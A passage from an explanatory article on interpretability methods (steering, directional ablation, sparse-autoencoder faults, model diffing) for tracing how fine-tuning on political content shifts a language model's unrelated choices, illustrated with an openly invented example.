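The log-odds rise by 0.40, close to the prediction. As controls, the team also steers along random vectors and 200 of its other axes, all scaled to the length of *p*. The random vectors have almost no effect, and 95 per cent of the other axes shift the log-odds by less than 0.15. The other axes are the stricter control because they carry meaning and may disturb the model as much as *p* does. The few axes with larger effects also have larger overlap ratios, consistent with the link between alignment and spillover that Kozlowski and Boutyline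 observed. If steering along *p* had raised the log-odds by 1.5, something besides the overlap between *p* and the choice would have to be contributing.

Steering the other way round, from road trips to politics, helps to distinguish overlap from an inferred person. Adding *v* moves the model's answers about policy slightly to the right, by 0.29. Overlap could cause this shift, but so could the model guessing what sort of person is speaking, if the road-trip texts sounded like people describing their own tastes. The team therefore builds *v* twice, once from neutral descriptions and once from first-person recommendations. If overlap causes the shift, both versions should produce it, as long as they overlap equally with politics, whereas if the model's guess about the speaker causes it, the neutral version should produce a much smaller shift.

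The steering result also helps estimate how much of the gap comes from overlap. When the two fine-tuned versions answer holiday questions, their activations differ along the political direction by 0.9 times the length of *p*. That difference should produce a gap of about 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36, or 49 per cent of the observed 0.73. If the versions differed by only 0.1 times that length, overlap would account for about 5 per cent of the gap, even if steering clearly worked.

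### Removing the political direction

The team next takes the political direction out of both fine-tuned versions while they answer the holiday questions:

*h*′ = *h* − (*p̂* · *h* − *m*) *p̂*

Here *p̂* is the political direction scaled to length 1, and *m* is the average reading along it in ordinary text. Setting the reading to this average is safer than setting it to zero, because zero may itself lie well to the left or right of what the model normally produces. The gap in log-odds falls from 0.73 to 0.32, so

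share removed = 1 − (effect after ablation / original effect) = 1 − 0.32 / 0.73 = 0.56

This is close to the 49 per cent that the steering result implied. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their similar results are better evidence together than either is alone. Removing any one of the other 200 axes usually changes the gap by less than 8 per cent.

The share is imprecise. If the remaining gap has a margin of error of ±0.15, the share could be anywhere from 36 to 77 per cent, before counting the error in the original gap. Shares for different directions can also overlap, so they needn't add up to 100 per cent. For example, removing the rural–urban axis might eliminate 50 per cent of the gap, mostly the same part that removing the political direction eliminates.

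Ablating a feature can fail to reveal its effect if the model has a redundant copy. Suppose a model recommends a road trip whenever either of two political features is active, and the two are always active together. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so each appears to have no effect, although together they cause the whole effect. Redundant features could explain why some of Tam's answers still leaned conservative after ablation.

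To check whether political information remains after the first removal, the invented team trains a new political probe, which still identifies the lean of 74 per cent of statements. The team removes that probe's direction too and repeats the process, including at later layers where the information might reappear, until new probes do little better than guessing. The gap is now 0.18, which makes the share 75 per cent. Removing this many directions might damage the model in general, so the team also removes the same number of unrelated directions and checks that the model can still answer ordinary factual questions.

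Removing the political direction also removes part of the holiday direction, because the two overlap. The share of the holiday direction's squared length that is lost equals the square of the cosine between them. Here the cosine is 0.24, so the loss is about 6 per cent, which hardly matters. With a cosine of 0.8 it would be 64 per cent, and the gap might shrink only because the model could no longer tell a road trip from a city break. Asking the model which of the two involves more driving would check for this.

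Even a share of 100 per cent would show only that the effect passes through the model's representation of politics. The model might still use the political direction to infer the speaker's character, so the other steps have to show how the representation affects the unrelated choices.

### When a sparse autoencoder merges or splits features

The team could instead remove entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, which doesn't require choosing political texts beforehand. But the dictionary may not match the model's features, and two of its known faults particularly affect correlated features.

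Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, tested what happens when an autoencoder's dictionary has too few entries. They trained a toy autoencoder with one entry on two features at right angles, the second of which appeared only when the first did. The entry included the second feature about a quarter as strongly as the first, because this reduced the average reconstruction error. When the second feature was less likely to appear with the first than without it, the entry included a negative amount of it. An autoencoder with an entry for each feature learned both correctly when they were correlated but each could appear without the other.

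A dictionary with an entry for conservatism but none for road trips could show an overlap between the two that the model itself doesn't have. The overlap would look convincing because it would come from the same correlation in the text that the team is trying to trace through the model.

The opposite fault, absorption, gets worse as the dictionary grows. An entry for American cities may be inactive on "Detroit" because a separate Detroit entry activates instead. Similarly, an entry for conservative politics might be inactive on texts about gun rights. Removing that entry would leave some of the political information in place, and the team would underestimate how much of the gap depends on that information.

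| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | One entry mixes correlated features | A general entry has gaps |
| Cause | Penalty on reconstruction errors | Penalty on the number of active entries |
| Worse when | The dictionary is small | The dictionary is large |
| Condition | Any correlation between features | One feature is a special case of another |
| Likely error here | False overlap | Incomplete ablation |

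Changing the dictionary's size reduces one fault but worsens the other. Chanin and colleagues tested dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 entries on Gemma 2 2B and found some hedging at every size, though far less in the larger ones. To measure it, they added 64 entries to a trained autoencoder, continued its training, and checked whether the old entries had shifted along the new ones' directions. The invented team could run the same test on a dictionary that lacks an entry for road trips. If the conservatism entry lost its road-trip component once road trips had their own entry, the earlier overlap came from the dictionary.

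The layer matters here too, since Tam's dictionary lost a little accuracy at layer 18 but none at the last layer. An autoencoder is good for finding candidates that nobody had thought of, and the team can then rebuild each one from matched texts and put it through the same steps.

### Other personas

The angles between a model's concept directions can change with the point of view it is prompted to write from, so the team repeats the steering test under several system prompts and recomputes both directions for each one.

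| System prompt (all values invented) | Overlap ratio | Predicted shift | Measured shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| American conservative | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| American liberal | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Travel agent, politics unstated | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The predictions assume that steering along the holiday direction is equally effective under every prompt, which the team has to check. The measured shifts follow the overlap, as the shared-feature explanation predicts. The conservative prompt is especially useful for testing whether steering works only by suggesting that the speaker is conservative. If it did, steering should add little once the prompt identifies the speaker as conservative, but it adds more than it did without that information.

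This argument has a gap, because a prompt may leave the model unsure how conservative the speaker is. The team can also state the speaker's taste in the prompt, for example by describing a conservative who dislikes driving. If the correlation comes from the model inferring a person, political steering should then have almost no effect, since the prompt already specifies what that person likes. Steering should still raise the log-odds if the representations overlap, even if the model keeps recommending the city break.

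### Breaking the tie

The last step changes the suspected cause. The team fine-tunes the original model on 2,000 short profiles in which politics and holiday preferences are unrelated: half of the conservatives and half of the liberals prefer city breaks. The team then repeats the left-leaning and right-leaning economics training from the beginning. The profiles must be balanced rather than reversed, because the model might learn from reversed profiles that conservatives prefer cities.

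Any extra data might weaken the effect. When Graham and colleagues added generic examples to their economics answers, the right-leaning version's political shift almost disappeared. The team therefore trains a control on 2,000 profiles that don't pair politics with anything relevant.

| Extra training (all values invented) | Overlap ratio | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| Profiles unrelated to holidays | 0.21 | 0.61 |
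| Profiles that break the tie | 0.08 | 0.27 |

Breaking the tie accounts for most of the fall in the gap, and the overlap falls too. This is the strongest evidence in the invented example, because the team altered the association and produced the predicted change in behaviour. The team should test with holidays and wordings that don't appear in the profiles, and check that associations it didn't alter, such as the one between politics and music, remain.

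If the gap had instead fallen while the overlap and the steering effect stayed the same, the model would probably have learned what to say in questions of this type without separating the concepts. Failing to reduce either would not rule out overlap, because an association can survive through other words, as the circle of months did in Karkada and colleagues' work.

### Finding correlations nobody thought to test

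In the procedure so far, the tester starts with a suspicion about road trips. A company that fine-tunes a model usually has no such suspicion and may not know which of the model's thousands of possible answers to check.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 pieces of unrelated text through models before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activations at a middle layer. To interpret each average, they inserted it into a prompt that leads the model to output related words. They also steered the fine-tuned model with it and examined what the model wrote.

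The traces were often obvious. Training only on lists of numbers had given one version of Qwen2.5 7B a preference for cats. Its average difference produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering with that difference turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into text about a cat café. The average difference for a version trained on risky financial advice produced "stocks" and "investments".

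Minder and colleagues measured how useful the traces were by giving them to a GPT-5 agent, which formed hypotheses about the training and tested them by prompting both models. Across 33 fine-tuned models, this agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

The goal of these tests was to identify the subject of the training data. A company that trains its own model already knows the subject and wants to know what else changed. If the team compared the hypothetical right-trained version with the left-trained one instead of the original, much of what both learned about economics would cancel out. The team could then compare the remaining difference with several thousand axes and write questions about the axes that align best with it. If the rural–urban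 axis ranked high, holidays would be an obvious subject to try.

Failing to find a trace is only weak evidence that training left the model's answers unchanged. Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting to data in which every example shares a theme, and they mostly removed the traces by mixing in ordinary text. But the left-leaning shift that Graham and colleagues found was still half as large after they diluted the data. Training on a diluted dataset could therefore leave little trace in the first five tokens and still change the model's answers.

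Prompting takes less compute because it needs no training. A company can put a few of its training examples into the prompt, ask a wide range of questions and see which answers change. This preview can miss a lot, as it did with Graham and colleagues' right-leaning examples. A persona prompt may reveal different associations. Both methods can identify more subjects to test, but neither can show that a dataset is safe.

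To cover a wider range of choices, the team can have a second model write 5,000 everyday questions and ask both fine-tuned versions each one. If each version answers every question 20 times, the difference between them on a single question has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so only very large shifts would be detectable. Averaging the differences across a theme of 100 similar questions reduces this to about 1.6 points if the answers vary independently. The team can look for promising themes in half of the questions and test them on the other half.

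The model that writes the questions may also produce mainly familiar stereotypes. If asked for choices that might divide liberals from conservatives, it will probably suggest trucks and lattes. Drawing subjects at random from a shop catalogue or an encyclopedia could reveal less obvious associations. An agent could then write more questions about the subjects that show a difference, as Minder and colleagues' agent did when it tested its hypotheses.

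Minder and colleagues also cite work that brings out rare behaviour by exaggerating the difference between two models' scores for the next token. In the invented case, the team would compute

exaggerated score = right-trained score + *k* × (right-trained score − left-trained score)

and let the model write with these scores. With *k* = 3, a preference that raises the score of "road" by 0.2 would raise it by a further 0.6. A slight lean that would take thousands of answers to detect might then be visible in a few. Large values of *k* also exaggerate accidents of training, so anything found this way needs testing at normal strength.

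### What needs the weights

Anyone who can send questions to a model can preview a dataset by prompting, compare personas and run automated questions. If the provider offers fine-tuning, outsiders can also train left-leaning and right-leaning versions and check whether examples that break the link between politics and the unrelated choice reduce the gap between the versions. Checking whether the overlap between the representations also falls requires the model's internal states, as do measuring directions, steering, ablation and comparing activations. In practice, that means having the weights or working for the company that has them. Exaggerating scores requires the scores for every candidate token, and commercial services may not supply all of them.

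To trace GPT-4.1's link between country music and criminal justice, outside researchers would have to look for the same link in an open-weight model. The two music versions of Gemma-3 12B differed very little, so the researchers would first need a model, or a larger training set, that produces a gap big enough to estimate how much of it each possible cause explains.
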